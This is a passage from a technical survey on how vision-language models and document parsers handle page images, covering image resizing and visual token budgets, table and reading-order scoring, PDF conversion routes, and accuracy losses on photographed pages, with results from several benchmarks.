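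The encoder's patches add a second constraint. In Qwen3-VL, each visual token covers a 32-by-32-pixel square. With ordinary line spacing, that square holds about one character of the full-size scan, five under the 1,500-pixel cap and more than 20 under the 750-pixel cap. The page takes about 8,600 tokens at full size, 1,550 under the first cap and 390 under the second.

In *Zoom Where the Answer Looks* (Hu, Xu and Hu, 2026), Qwen3-VL-8B with 392 visual tokens per image averaged 81.8 on five benchmarks of documents, charts and other text-rich images. With 98 tokens, it averaged 47.9. For the A4 page, 392 tokens corresponds almost exactly to the 750-pixel cap, and 98 would leave the type between four and five pixels high. The benchmarks contain many images with larger lettering, so the model would probably score below 81.8 on full pages of 10-point type.

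### Fixed sizes, tiles and continuous resizing

The simplest method resizes every image to the same dimensions. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) describes a document-reading model whose smallest setting squeezes any page into a square of 512 by 512 pixels. An A4 page is taller than it is wide, so this also flattens the letters. A larger setting keeps the page's proportions and fills the rest of a square of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with blank margin, which uses tokens on empty space.

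InternVL uses tiling. According to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026), its software chooses the grid of up to 12 tiles whose proportions best match the image, then resizes the image to fill that grid. It cuts the result into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, each of which becomes 256 visual tokens. If there is more than one tile, the model also receives a small copy of the whole image. Tiling lets an encoder built for small squares handle a large page, but a tile edge can cut through a word or separate a number from its row label. The small copy shows the layout, although its text is usually too small to read.

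Qwen models since Qwen2-VL keep the image's proportions, resize each side to a whole number of patches, and produce more tokens as the image gets larger. The table applies each rule to the A4 scan.

| Rule | Page size at the encoder | 10-point type | Visual tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-OCR, 512-pixel square | 512 × 512 | 6 pixels | 64 |
| DeepSeek-OCR, padded 1,024-pixel square | 724 × 1,024 | 12 pixels | 256, of which about 181 cover the page |
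| InternVL, up to 12 tiles | 896 × 1,344 | 16 pixels | 1,792 |
| Qwen3.6, default limits | 2,496 × 3,520 | 42 pixels | 8,580 |

Rescanning the page at 600 dots per inch would not help in the InternVL row. The scan would have the same proportions, so the software would use the same grid, two tiles wide and three high, and the type would again shrink to 16 pixels.

Token counts are not comparable between models either. DeepSeek-OCR converts a 1,024 × 1,024-pixel image into 256 tokens, while Qwen3-VL converts it into 1,024. A figure such as "1,000 tokens per page" therefore means little without the model's name.

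### Limits that users rarely see

Qwen's default limits accept the full scan, but software built around a model often sets lower limits. Jo, Jang and Mo (*Loud and Clear*, 2026) examined the published settings of five systems that search a document collection and pass the relevant pages to a vision-language model. They applied each system's settings to the same scientific pages using one Qwen image processor. Depending on the system, the model would receive an average of 718 to 2,680 visual tokens per question, for one or two pages. One system, VisDoM, caps each page at 655,360 pixels, which would leave 10-point type about 11 pixels high. Converting settings from one processor to another is approximate, and the study did not measure how accurately the original systems answer questions.

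Commercial services also limit image size. In 2025, Anthropic's service reduced any image with a long edge above 1,568 pixels or a size above roughly 1,600 tokens. The token limit left the type on the A4 page about 15 pixels high. For GPT-4o in its high-detail setting, OpenAI fitted the image inside a 2,048-pixel square and then reduced the shorter side to 768 pixels, which left the type about 13 pixels high. Google's Gemini models divided larger images into tiles and counted 258 tokens for each. Providers change these rules when they release new models, so the 2025 figures may not apply to a system bought today. All three companies published their rules for developers, but someone who uploads a scan through another firm's application may never see them and gets no warning that the page was reduced.

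The token count that a provider reports with each answer offers a way to check. Li, Lan and Zhou (2025), in *Text or Pixels?*, recorded these counts for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini:

| Image size | Tokens reported |
| --- | --- |
| 600 × 800 | 783 |
| 600 × 1,000 | 998 |
| 750 × 1,000 | 1,258 |

The three counts fit a rate of 1.62 tokens per 32-pixel patch, plus about 14 tokens for the accompanying text. A tester can send the same page at increasing sizes, and if the count stops rising, the service has probably begun to shrink the image. This test works less well for tiled models, whose count may hardly change with image size.

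### How much text fits in a token

Li and colleagues also tested how accuracy changes as a fixed number of visual tokens represents more text. They hid one number in a long irrelevant passage, typeset the passage as an image, and asked the model for the number. As the text per visual token increased, accuracy stayed close to the model's accuracy on the same passage as ordinary text, then dropped sharply. GPT-4.1-mini stayed within three points of its text-only accuracy up to about 1.6 to 1.9 text tokens (short words or parts of longer ones) per visual token, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did so up to about 2.0 to 2.4. Each setting used only 100 passages, so the exact position of the drop is uncertain.

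The drop is a problem for anyone who tests a system on typical pages and then uses it on dense ones. A 12-line invoice may be on the flat part of the curve, while a price list in the same type size but with no white space is past the point where the drop begins.

Specialised training shifts that limit considerably. DeepSeek-OCR transcribed pages with 97% precision when there were fewer than 10 text tokens per visual token, about 90% at 10 to 12, and about 60% at 20. The comparison with the hidden-number test is loose, because Wei and colleagues trained the model mostly on text-reading material and tested it on copying pages. The results still suggest that no single density is safe for all models. Even at 97% precision, roughly 30 tokens on a page of 1,000 are wrong. The figure probably overstates how well the model reads invoice numbers, which it can't guess from context.

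### A scaling law for model size and tokens

An operator with a fixed computing budget can spend it on a larger language model or on more visual tokens. Zhao and colleagues fitted an equation to this trade-off:

error = floor + A/N^α + B/R^β

Error is the share of questions answered wrongly, N is the number of parameters in the language model, and R is the number of visual tokens. A and B set the size of the two reducible parts of the error, and α and β set how fast each part shrinks. The floor is the error that would remain if both N and R grew without limit.

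The study covered 26 models from the InternVL and QwenVL families, whose language models have roughly 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model was tested on four multiple-choice benchmarks of high-resolution images, in 25 combinations of benchmark and image size, with the long edge ranging from 224 to 4,096 pixels. This produced 650 measured error rates from about 537,000 answers.

In the equation fitted to Qwen3-VL's results on HR-Bench, a test of small details in large photographs, the floor contributes 0.1 points of error at 6.6 billion parameters and 1,135 tokens, model size contributes 3.6 and the token budget contributes 34.3. Quadrupling the tokens multiplies the token term by 4^−0.162, or 0.80, and removes about 7 points of error, while quadrupling the model size removes only about 2.3. By the paper's estimate, quadrupling the tokens also requires less computation than quadrupling the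 model size, since it multiplies the language model's computation by about 2.9.

The equation explains 89.8% of the variation in the measured error rates and is typically off by about 4 points. Zhao and colleagues fitted it separately to 20 combinations of model series and benchmark, with five free parameters each, which makes a close fit easier to achieve. For configurations left out of the fit, the predictions were typically off by about 6 points, but they were still useful for choosing between configurations. The configuration with the lowest predicted error was on average 0.76 points worse than the best one available, while those chosen by simple rules, such as always taking the largest model, were 4 to 8 points worse.

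It is less certain that the two terms simply add, as the name "Separable Law" implies. A version that multiplies model size and tokens fitted clearly worse. But a version with an interaction term predicted some left-out configurations better when all groups shared exponents, and about equally well when each group had its own.

Zhao and colleagues write that about a third of questions stay wrong at every scale, but they include any question on which a model series averaged below 20%, so some configurations did answer correctly. Most of the fitted floors for reading text were practically zero. This is encouraging for document work, although the fits extrapolate to budgets that nobody has tested. The highest floor, 78%, was for reasoning about aerial and satellite scenes.

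### Why the pixels rose and the tokens did not

Increasing the long edge from 224 to 2,048 pixels multiplied QwenVL's token count by 34 to 88, depending on the series and benchmark. InternVL's token count rose by a median factor of only 1.22. Its software sets the tile grid mainly by the image's proportions, so it usually enlarges a 224-pixel image to fill the same grid as a 2,048-pixel image of the same scene. The number of tiles stayed the same for 70% of questions.

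This makes the InternVL exponents hard to interpret. In nine of the 12 InternVL groups, β reached the upper limit of 10 that the researchers had set. This probably happened because error fell as the images became more detailed while R hardly changed, and the equation can attribute the improvement only to R. In effect, the InternVL runs varied image detail, while the QwenVL runs varied detail and tokens together. Zhao and colleagues advise using extra budget for a larger language model with InternVL and for more tokens with QwenVL. The QwenVL advice seems sound on these benchmarks, but the InternVL advice depends on exponents that the data could not determine.

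Jo and colleagues separated the effect of image detail from that of the number of visual tokens. They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on pages known to contain the answer, which ruled out search errors. The questions were about 1,600 from SciEGQA, a set of scientific documents, and about 1,500 from ViDoRe-v3, which covers several other kinds of document. The researchers first shrank each page to a chosen intermediate size, which fixed how much detail survived, then resized it to reach a chosen number of visual tokens. Enlarging a shrunken page adds tokens but can't restore lost detail. Both size columns in the table are in visual tokens per question.

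| Detail kept | Tokens given to the model | SciEGQA accuracy (%) | ViDoRe-v3 accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 65.7 | 42.5 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 75.5 | 50.0 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 77.8 | 51.6 |
| 1,000 | 16,000 | 78.3 | 51.2 |
| 4,000 | 16,000 | 79.6 | 54.8 |
| 16,000 | 16,000 | 80.0 | 55.2 |

Most of the improvement came from enlargement alone. On SciEGQA, accuracy rose by 14.2 points between the first row and the last, and 12.6 of those points came from giving the model the same shrunken page at 16,000 tokens. On ViDoRe-v3, enlargement accounted for 8.7 of the 12.8 points gained. A plausible explanation is that the text in the shrunken page was still legible, but too many characters shared each token. At 1,000 tokens, 10-point type on a single A4 page is about 14 pixels high, with about eight characters to a token. Enlargement spreads those characters over more tokens.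 It would presumably help much less with a page shrunk to five-pixel type, where the strokes are lost. The last step on SciEGQA, from 79.6 to 80.0, is a difference of only six questions and could easily be chance.

Repeating the pages or adding blank ones worked less well than one larger view at every budget from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens, so extra computation does not explain the gain. Cutting each page into four tiles with no view of the whole also did worse at every budget. All these results come from one Qwen model and English documents. In the corruption tests on MMBench and MMMU-Pro, however, enlargement was among the most harmful alterations. Those questions depend less on dense small text, which may explain the difference.

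A comparison by NVIDIA (2025) points to the same effect of enlargement in a different model. While developing Nemotron Nano V2 VL, a 12-billion-parameter model for reading documents, the company trained three versions. One received images as 512-pixel tiles, another received whole images at their native resolution, and the third received whole images resized to the dimensions the tiling software would have chosen.

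| Benchmark | Tiling | Native resolution | Whole image at tiling size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OCRBench | 84.5 | 82.8 | 85.3 |
| OCRBench-V2, English | 61.4 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| OCRBench-V2, Chinese | 40.5 | 45.3 | 42.7 |
| DocVQA | 94.5 | 95.1 | 94.9 |
| Average of ten benchmarks | 75.0 | 74.8 | 75.1 |

NVIDIA traced the OCRBench loss at native resolution to small images, which the tiling software sometimes enlarges greatly. Enlarging the images without tiling them recovered the loss. Scores on the English half of OCRBench-V2 did not recover, and NVIDIA did not explain why. The two methods had similar average scores, but tiling was 3.8 points better than native resolution on the English half of one benchmark and 4.8 points worse on the Chinese half. NVIDIA picked the best of ten saved versions for each method, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

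A third option is to use more of the tokens on the relevant part of the page. With 16,000 tokens per question, Jo and colleagues raised SciEGQA accuracy from 80.0% to 83.7% by giving three-quarters of the budget to enlarged crops around the known answer. A similar split lowered accuracy on ViDoRe-v3 from 55.2% to 52.6%, apparently because crops can lose headings and captions. A working system also has to find the right region itself, which is harder when the page is too small to read. Hu and colleagues found that the area Qwen3-VL-4B attended to most while processing the correct answer covered 83% of the relevant text on a high-resolution page but only 54% at 98 tokens. They trained the model to predict from the low-resolution page where it would have attended on the high-resolution one. At 98 tokens, this beat several earlier zooming methods by 12 points or more.

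### What to record

An image test is repeatable only if another tester can reproduce the input the encoder received. The test record needs the image's dimensions after each resize, the resizing method, any cropping or padding, and the limits on pixels or tiles. The file's original dimensions and resolution in dots per inch are not enough. The record should also give the exact model and image-processor versions and the number of visual tokens for each image. For a commercial service, testers can record the date and any image-detail setting in place of the processor version. The reported token count is often the only evidence of how the service processed the image.

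For the A4 scan, such a record might read: "2,480 × 3,508 pixels; portal reduced to 1,060 × 1,500, bicubic with antialiasing; Qwen3-VL processor, default limits, 1,056 × 1,504; 1,551 visual tokens." If several pages share one budget, the record should also include the number of pages, because adding a page can shrink all the others.

Measuring the token count is better than calculating it from the image size. Zhao and colleagues logged it for every answer. Without that log, they could have mistaken InternVL's nearly constant budget for a ninefold increase in image length. Published work often omits such settings. When Jo and colleagues audited SV-RAG, one of their five document systems, they had to take its tile limit from a later version of the code and could not confirm that the original experiments had used the same limit.

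## Layout, tables and file conversion

A system can get the meaning of a page wrong even when every character is sharp and the model has enough visual tokens to read them all. A parser turns the two-dimensional page into a single string of text, and any information conveyed by position is lost unless the parser writes it into that string.

### Meaning that depends on position

On a two-column page, a parser that reads straight across joins lines from unrelated sentences. A parser that flattens formulas loses their grouping, so (a + b) over c can come out as a + b/c. The problem is worse with forms, where a mark's meaning may depend entirely on its position. If a patient ticks a box between the words "Yes" and "No", the text "Yes X No" doesn't show which answer the tick belongs to.

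Small formatting can matter as much as layout. *ParseBench* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a crossed-out old price beside a new one. If conversion drops the line, both prices look valid. Losing superscript formatting similarly joins footnote marks to the text before them, so a count of 45 with a raised 2 can become 452. A footnote can also be pages away from what it qualifies. *GDP.pdf*, a benchmark of professional documents, describes files in which the deciding fact is in a footnote three pages from the relevant flowchart.

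In tables, one printed label often applies to several columns or rows. A table that runs over a page break may print its headers only once, which leaves the numbers on the second page unlabeled. A parser can also drop labels from a clean page. In one case from *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, a parser omitted the label "Social" and its 25% weight from a set of environmental, social and governance scores but kept all three scores.

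### Reading order error

A scoring program measures reading order by numbering the blocks of a page in their correct sequence and computing the normalised edit distance between that sequence and the parser's. Suppose a page has blocks 1 and 2 in the left column and 3 and 4 in the right. A parser that reads across the columns outputs 1, 3, 2, 4. Two of the four positions are wrong, so the reading order error is 0.5, even if the parser extracts the text of every block perfectly.

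The error score is a poor measure of how badly the text is damaged. A parser that outputs the right column first produces the order 3, 4, 1, 2, which scores 1.0, the worst possible result, even though both columns are intact. ParseBench instead checks whether each piece of text comes before the one that should follow it. Both parsers would pass two of the three checks on these four blocks.

*Dr. DocBench* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 systems recover reading order on difficult pages from books in 52 subject areas. All 12 did worse on pages with two or more columns. GPT-5.5's error rose from 0.14 on single-column pages to 0.23 on multi-column pages, and Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 0.16 to 0.26. The single-column and multi-column pages were not matched pairs, so some of the gap may come from other features of multi-column books.

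### One merged header cell

In the following table, each year is a single merged cell that covers two columns.

| | 2024 | | 2025 | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Region | Sales | Costs | Sales | Costs |
| North | 120 | 80 | 150 | 95 |
| South | 60 | 45 | 70 | 50 |

Parsers usually write such tables in HTML, where a cell can state how many columns it spans. Suppose the parser gives "2024" a span of one instead of two. HTML places cells from left to right, so "2025" moves one column to the left and covers the 2024 costs and the 2025 sales, leaving the last column without a year. The figures are unchanged, but anyone who looks up North's costs for 2025 finds 80 instead of 95.

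The usual score for tables is tree-edit-distance similarity (TEDS). It treats the table as a tree, with the table at the root, a branch for each row and a leaf for each cell. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Real5-OmniDocBench*, give the formula as

TEDS = 1 − EditDist(G_a, G_p) / max(|G_a|, |G_p|)

where G_a and G_p are the correct and predicted trees and |G| is the number of nodes in a tree. EditDist is the lowest total cost of turning one tree into the other. Under the usual costs, inserting or deleting a node costs 1, and so does correcting a cell's span. A cell with the right span but the wrong text costs the normalised edit distance between the two texts.

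The example's tree has one table node, four rows and 18 cells, or 23 nodes in total. One span is wrong, so TEDS is 1 − 1/23, or 95.7 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. With 20 regions instead of two, the tree would have 131 nodes and the same mistake would score 99.2. Yet it would put 20 cost figures under the wrong year and leave another 20 with no year.

Zhang and colleagues propose a score called TableRecordMatch, which treats each row as a record whose values are labelled by their column headers. For each matched pair of rows, it divides the number of values that agree under the same header by the number of distinct headers in either version. It averages the results over all rows, counting unmatched rows as zero. In the example, the region, the 2024 sales and the 2025 sales agree. The two versions contain six distinct headers, counting "Costs" without a year as one, so each row scores 3/6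 and the overall score is 50, regardless of the number of regions.

Two other changes to the same table show how far the measures can disagree:

| Parser output | Effect on meaning | TEDS | TableRecordMatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "2024" spans one column instead of two | 2024 costs appear under 2025 | 95.7 | 50 |
| The two year labels change places | Every figure has the wrong year | 97.8 | 20 |
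| The 2025 columns come first, with their labels | None | 73.2 | 100 |

Swapping the labels "2024" and "2025" lowers the TEDS score only slightly because they differ by one character in four. Moving whole columns lowers it much more, although it changes no facts. Zhang and colleagues developed LlamaParse, which came first on their benchmark, but the arithmetic is the same whoever proposed the measure. Their headline table score averages TableRecordMatch with GriTS, another structural measure, which reduces the penalty for wrong headers. A buyer who needs particular figures could ignore both measures and count how often the system returns the right value for a given row, year and heading.

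### Four routes from file to model

A PDF can reach a language model as extracted text, optical character recognition (OCR) output, page images, or text and images together.

| Route | Preserved | Lost or at risk | Settings that matter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded text layer | Exact characters, if the font data are sound | Ruled lines, shading, strike-outs, often column order and table grids | Extraction software, sorting by position, handling of form fields |
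| OCR | Words and their positions, including on scans | Individual characters, usually colour and ruled lines | Image resolution, language, text-only or layout mode |
| Rendered page image | The whole visual arrangement | Certainty about individual characters | Rendering resolution, pixel and token limits, pages per request |
| Text with image | Exact characters and visual arrangement | Consistency, when the two disagree | All of the above, and whether the text includes coordinates |

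The text layer of a PDF is a set of instructions for drawing characters at given points. For a page exported from a word processor, it is the safest source for a long account number, because the file stores the digits themselves rather than an image of them. But many PDFs contain nothing that marks a row or a column, and the drawing order can differ from the reading order. A strike-out is often a separate line drawn over the text, so the extracted text may not show it. Scanned PDFs have either no text layer or one written by OCR software, whose mistakes look the same as correct text. An operator who sends both text and image therefore needs a rule for when they disagree. A reasonable rule would be to trust the text layer on exported pages and flag the conflict on scans.

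The resolution at which a page is rendered sets the height of its type in pixels, before any later shrinking. *OmniDocBench*, OpenDataLab's standard test of document parsing, once supplied its newspaper and note pages at 72 dots per inch, which makes 10-point type 10 pixels high. Version 1.5 raised this to 200 dots per inch, or about 28 pixels, so scores on those pages from before and after the change are based on images of different resolutions.

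The output format can lose structure that the parser recovered correctly. Plain Markdown, a common format for text sent to language models, does not support merged cells. If a "2024" header spans the sales and costs columns, a converter that writes it only above sales leaves the costs without a year. Repeating the label in every column, as in "2024 Sales" and "2024 Costs", avoids this. *WeVisDoc* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a parser that writes text in Markdown, formulas in LaTeX and tables in HTML with row and column spans.

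Controlled comparisons of the four routes are hard to find. An ideal test would send the same documents to the same model by each route. Li and colleagues' hidden-number test compared two of them, text and page image, but used plain running text without columns or tables, where the routes should differ most.

ParseBench tested conventional extraction services and vision-language models on the same pages, so the products differed as well as the extraction methods. Amazon's Textract, an OCR service, scored 84.6 on tables and 3.7 on meaningful formatting such as strike-outs, superscripts and headings. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which reads the pages directly, scored 89.9 on tables and 58.4 on formatting. However, Microsoft's Azure service, which also uses OCR, scored 51.9 on formatting. Textract's low formatting score therefore reflects what that product outputs more than it reflects OCR in general.

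### Near-perfect scores and harder pages

Ouyang (2025), in *OmniDocBench*, introduced the benchmark with nine types of document. The current version, 1.6, dates from April 2026 and has 1,651 pages, including 296 new ones chosen for their difficulty. Its overall score is

Overall = ((1 − text edit distance) × 100 + table TEDS + formula CDM) / 3

where CDM compares the characters of a formula after rendering it. Reading order is reported separately and doesn't count towards the total.

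According to *MinerU2.5-Pro* (2026), version 1.6 also fixed a scoring rule that could give a correct formula almost no credit if the parser had divided it into a different number of blocks from the answer key. The new scoring program tries several ways of splitting and joining the output and keeps the best match.

The specialist parser MinerU2.5-Pro scored 95.69 in its developers' own test. OpenDataLab lists it at 95.75, and *LongDocBench* (2026) found 95.96. These scores for the same parser differ by up to 0.27 points, so a lead of a few tenths of a point over another parser means little. On the original 1,355 pages, the top three parsers were within half a point of each other, but on the difficult pages MinerU2.5-Pro led two close rivals by about two points.

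These scores probably overstate how well the parsers would do elsewhere. MinerU2.5-Pro's developers adjusted the mix of training material to suit the weights in the overall score, then used edit distance, TEDS and CDM as rewards in the last stage of training. They kept the difficult test pages out of training, but a parser trained this way can still learn to favour what raises its TEDS score over what a reader needs. Yu and colleagues' larger model scored 95.38 on OmniDocBench but 79.59 on the clean pages of PureDocBench.

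On Dr. DocBench, GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, 61.94. Yang and colleagues chose the benchmark's 4,514 pages from books on which three parsers disagreed, so the score reflects performance on hard material rather than typical office files. The three parsers, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, MinerU and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are also among the systems evaluated, although Yang and colleagues write that the two groups are distinct. Choosing pages that these three had trouble with probably lowers their scores relative to the others.

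All 12 systems had lower TEDS scores on tables with coloured backgrounds than on plain ones. GPT-5.5 scored 35.4 with colour and 62.3 without. Eight of the 12 scored higher on tables without borders than on those with them, including GPT-5.5, which rose from 51.5 to 74.9. The other four scored lower, including Kimi K2.5, which fell from 49.1 to 21.4. Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that most models rely heavily on visible grid lines. Kimi transcribed one borderless table correctly but in Markdown instead of the requested HTML, so some of its drop may come from not following the format instruction.

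### Text and tables that continue overleaf

OmniDocBench scores each page separately, so it can't show whether a parser joins the two halves of a table split across pages. *MPDocBench-Parse* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 433 whole documents totalling 3,246 pages. The table gives the best result for each task, with edit distances converted so that higher is better.

| Task | Best specialist parser | Best general model |
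| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 95.9 | 93.0 |
| Reading order | 91.5 | 87.3 |
| Formulas (CDM) | 90.0 | 88.8 |
| Tables (TEDS) | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| Joining split paragraphs | 85.3 | 81.3 |
| Joining split tables (TEDS) | 88.1 | 61.3 |
| Heading hierarchy (TEDS) | 50.8 | 42.3 |

The score of 61.3 for split tables overstates how well the general models handle them. Zhou and colleagues also checked directly whether each model had joined the right pieces across pages, and only two specialist parsers, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 and MinerU2.5, did this well. Most of the others joined no tables across pages but still averaged 60 to 65 on TEDS, probably because the scoring program matched the complete table with its largest fragment. GLM-OCR, one of the parsers that joined none, scored 66.7 on tables that covered two pages, 52.9 on three and 31.9 on four. Scores would be expected to fall roughly like this if the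 largest fragment held a smaller share of the table as the number of pages increased.

This makes later improvements hard to interpret. *DocSEAM* (2026), which adds an encoder that combines information from neighbouring pages, reports that its method raised the score for split tables from 55.8 to 62.9, which is still no better than the scores of models that joined no tables. Its error on split paragraphs fell from 0.341 to 0.172, but FireRed-OCR had already reached 0.178 by joining paragraphs only within pages. The average alone therefore doesn't establish that *DocSEAM*'s method works across page breaks.

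Split tables matter most in finance. The test set in *LingDT-VL-OCR* (2026) has 1,044 financial tables, 472 of which span at least two pages, but its developers deliberately favoured such tables, so the natural share is probably lower. Longer files also need their headings in the right hierarchy, since a clause may apply only within its section. On LongDocBench, five parsers that had scored above 93.5 on OmniDocBench's single pages reached at best 0.55 out of 1 for heading hierarchy and 0.63 for linking tables and figures to related content. *Unlimited OCR Works 2* (2026) extends such tests to documents of 103 to 300 pages.

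Sending more pages in each request lets the model see both halves of a table split across pages, but reading order, text and tables all got worse when Yang and colleagues tried between one and 15 pages at a time. Claude Opus 4.6's reading order error rose from 0.24 to 0.69 and GPT-5.5's from 0.16 to 0.47. Results for formulas changed little, presumably because a formula rarely depends on the next page.

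PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 and MinerU2.5 instead parse each page separately, then use explicit rules to join tables on adjacent pages. This currently looks like the better configuration for operators whose files contain long tables. In Zhou and colleagues' test, specialist parsers that work in separate stages, as these two do, also had the smallest drop in score on long files. They scored about 3 points lower on documents of 17 or more pages than on those of up to four, while general models scored about 6 points lower. But neither PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 nor MinerU2.5 joined paragraphs across pages, so a contract clause that continues onto the next page would still reach the next model in two pieces.

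## Scanned and photographed pages

Many pages reach a parser as phone photographs, with tilted or curved lines of text and a shadow across one corner. Tilt and curvature cause different errors from blur and noise, because they move text instead of obscuring it. A parser can recognise every character on a tilted invoice and still put an amount in the wrong row.

### What a camera does to a page

If someone holds a phone 40 cm from the centre of an A4 page whose top leans away at 30 degrees, the top edge is about 47 cm from the lens and the bottom edge about 33 cm, so type at the top appears nearly a third smaller than type at the bottom. The sides of each column also converge towards the top. Curved paper distorts type within a single line. Near the spine of an open book, where the paper may turn 60 degrees away from the camera, letters appear half their normal width and the line bends.

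A shadow leaves most letters legible, but its edge can look like a ruled line. A camera flash can wash out part of the page so that thin strokes disappear. Cui and colleagues found that older parsing tools often misidentified reflections as layout boundaries.

Photographs of screens have a further problem. The screen and the camera's sensor are both grids, and if the two grids have nearly the same spacing in the photograph, they drift in and out of step across it. This produces moiré, a pattern of light and dark bands. If each screen pixel covers p camera pixels, and p is slightly above 1, the bands repeat every

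p / (p − 1)

camera pixels. With p = 1.05 they repeat every 21 pixels, about the height of a line of small type. Moving the phone closer, so that p = 1.10, reduces this to 11 pixels. The bands often have coloured edges, because the screen's red, green and blue stripes fall out of step with the sensor at slightly different points. Shrinking the photograph is a poor remedy, since the bands are wider than the strokes of the letters and the strokes disappear first.

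### Cutting tilted text into rectangles

Many specialist parsers work in stages. A layout detector draws a box around each paragraph, table and formula, the software crops each box, and a recogniser reads each crop separately. The boxes are usually upright rectangles, which suit flat scans but not tilted photographs.

For example, a paragraph 80 mm wide and 60 mm high, tilted by 5 degrees, needs an upright rectangle of 85 by 67 mm to contain it. At two opposite corners, the rectangle extends nearly 7 mm above or below the paragraph, enough for a line and a half of ordinary type, so the cut-out includes fragments of the neighbouring paragraphs. A tighter rectangle would exclude them but cut words off the paragraph itself. The recogniser can't correct either mistake because it works only from the cut-out, which doesn't contain the missing words or show that a stray fragment belongs elsewhere.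 Rotating the rectangle would solve the problem for a tilted page but not for a curved one.

*TeleOCR* (Cai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a parser from China Telecom that marks page regions with outlines instead of rectangles. The parser predicts a series of points along the edge of each region, with more points where the edge bends sharply. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, a small parser from Baidu, also defines boxes with more than two points.

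People often blame rectangular boxes for the trouble specialist parsers have with photographs. If the boxes were the main cause, parsers that read the whole page in a single pass should lose much less accuracy than parsers that first cut it into boxes. PureDocBench includes enough parsers of both kinds to test this.

### PureDocBench

PureDocBench contains 1,475 new pages generated from HTML, each in three versions. The clean version is a direct rendering. The digital version adds one of ten kinds of simulated damage, such as fax artefacts, heavy compression or uneven lighting. The real version is a photograph of a print, photocopy or screen, or a screenshot with social-media compression. All three versions of a page share the same correct answers, so they form matched pairs.

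*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* reports results for 58 models, using the average of the text, table (TEDS) and formula scores. On average, the models scored 3.34 points lower on the digital pages than on the clean pages, and 11.61 points lower on the real ones.

| Model family | Models | Average clean score | Loss on digital pages | Loss on real pages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-stage specialists | 13 | 67.3 | 5.17 | 14.23 |
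| End-to-end specialists | 19 | 68.9 | 4.14 | 12.99 |
| General vision-language models | 26 | 69.6 | 1.84 | 9.30 |

End-to-end specialist models, which read the page in a single pass, lost almost as much on real pages as the multi-stage ones. The difference of 1.2 points is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be chance. Rectangular boxes no doubt cause some errors, but they can't explain most of the loss.

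General models lost clearly less than both kinds of specialist, although they started from a slightly higher average. Part of their advantage probably comes from size, since most of the specialists are small and some of the general models have hundreds of billions of parameters. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the loss on real pages fell from 12.84 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 9.98 at 4 billion and 6.15 at 27 billion. The five Qwen models with 4 billion parameters or fewer lost 11.6 points on average, only slightly less than the end-to-end specialists. Buyers therefore have little reason to expect a small general model to be much more robust than a small specialist.

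The losses also changed the ranking.

| Model | Type | Clean | Digital | Real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TeleOCR | Multi-stage specialist | 87.16 | 79.40 | 69.08 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | General | 83.04 | 81.03 | 74.99 |
| Claude Opus 5 | General | 82.99 | 72.94 | 75.27 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General | 79.97 | 79.11 | 75.73 |
| WeVisDoc-4B | End-to-end specialist | 79.59 | 77.99 | 69.14 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | Multi-stage specialist | 64.46 | 59.29 | 54.24 |

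TeleOCR fell from first place on clean pages to eighth on real ones, while Gemini 3.6 Flash rose from sixth to first. TeleOCR lost the most on text recognition, where its error rose from 0.120 on clean pages to 0.338 on real ones, slightly above Gemini's 0.310. Gemini also scored higher on real pages for formulas (76.27 against 64.69) and tables (81.96 against 76.32). TeleOCR still had the lower reading order error on real pages (0.352 against 0.406), but the overall score doesn't include reading order. A firm that photographs pages with several columns might still prefer TeleOCR, while one that photographs price lists probably has more reason to choose Gemini.

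Two results look odd. Claude Opus 5 did worse on the digital pages than on the real ones, and the older Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.94 points higher on real pages than on clean ones. Photographing a page is unlikely to make it easier to read. Truncated answers, format errors or ordinary variation between runs could cause such differences, so a gap of a point or two between models on PureDocBench isn't reliable.

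The lost points can mean a missing ingredient or a wrong price. On a slanted photograph of a creased menu, MinerU2.5-Pro omitted "Hazelnut" from a dish's ingredients, although it had read the word on both the clean and the digital versions. On a compressed screenshot, another model changed a subscription price of $99–499 a month to $39–99.

### Why the simulated damage was too mild

On PureDocBench, the models lost about three and a half times as many points from real capture as from simulated damage. A company that had tested only on the digital pages would have badly underestimated how many points its model would lose on photographs.

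A small part of the difference comes from pages that people couldn't read either. When PureDocBench removed the 83 unreadable recaptures, the scores of 51 models on real photographs rose by 2.32 points on average, and no model moved more than two places in the ranking. The remaining loss on legible photographs is roughly 9 points, almost three times the digital loss.

The rest probably has more to do with the choice of damage than with simulation itself. The team set the digital damage to "moderate" severity. Only two of the ten kinds, geometric distortion and book binding, mainly change the shape of the page, and the team applied each to about 148 pages. Most digital pages therefore kept nearly straight lines of text, while many of the real pages were photographed with a handheld phone.

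A harsher simulation can produce much larger losses. *DocPTBench* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested parsers on 981 simulated photographs of pages and 400 real ones, which showed 100 pages under four conditions each. The normalised edit distance, multiplied by 100, rose by an average of 25 points for specialist parsers and 18 points for general models (the paper writes these differences as percentages). PureDocBench uses a different score, so the sizes of the losses are not directly comparable.

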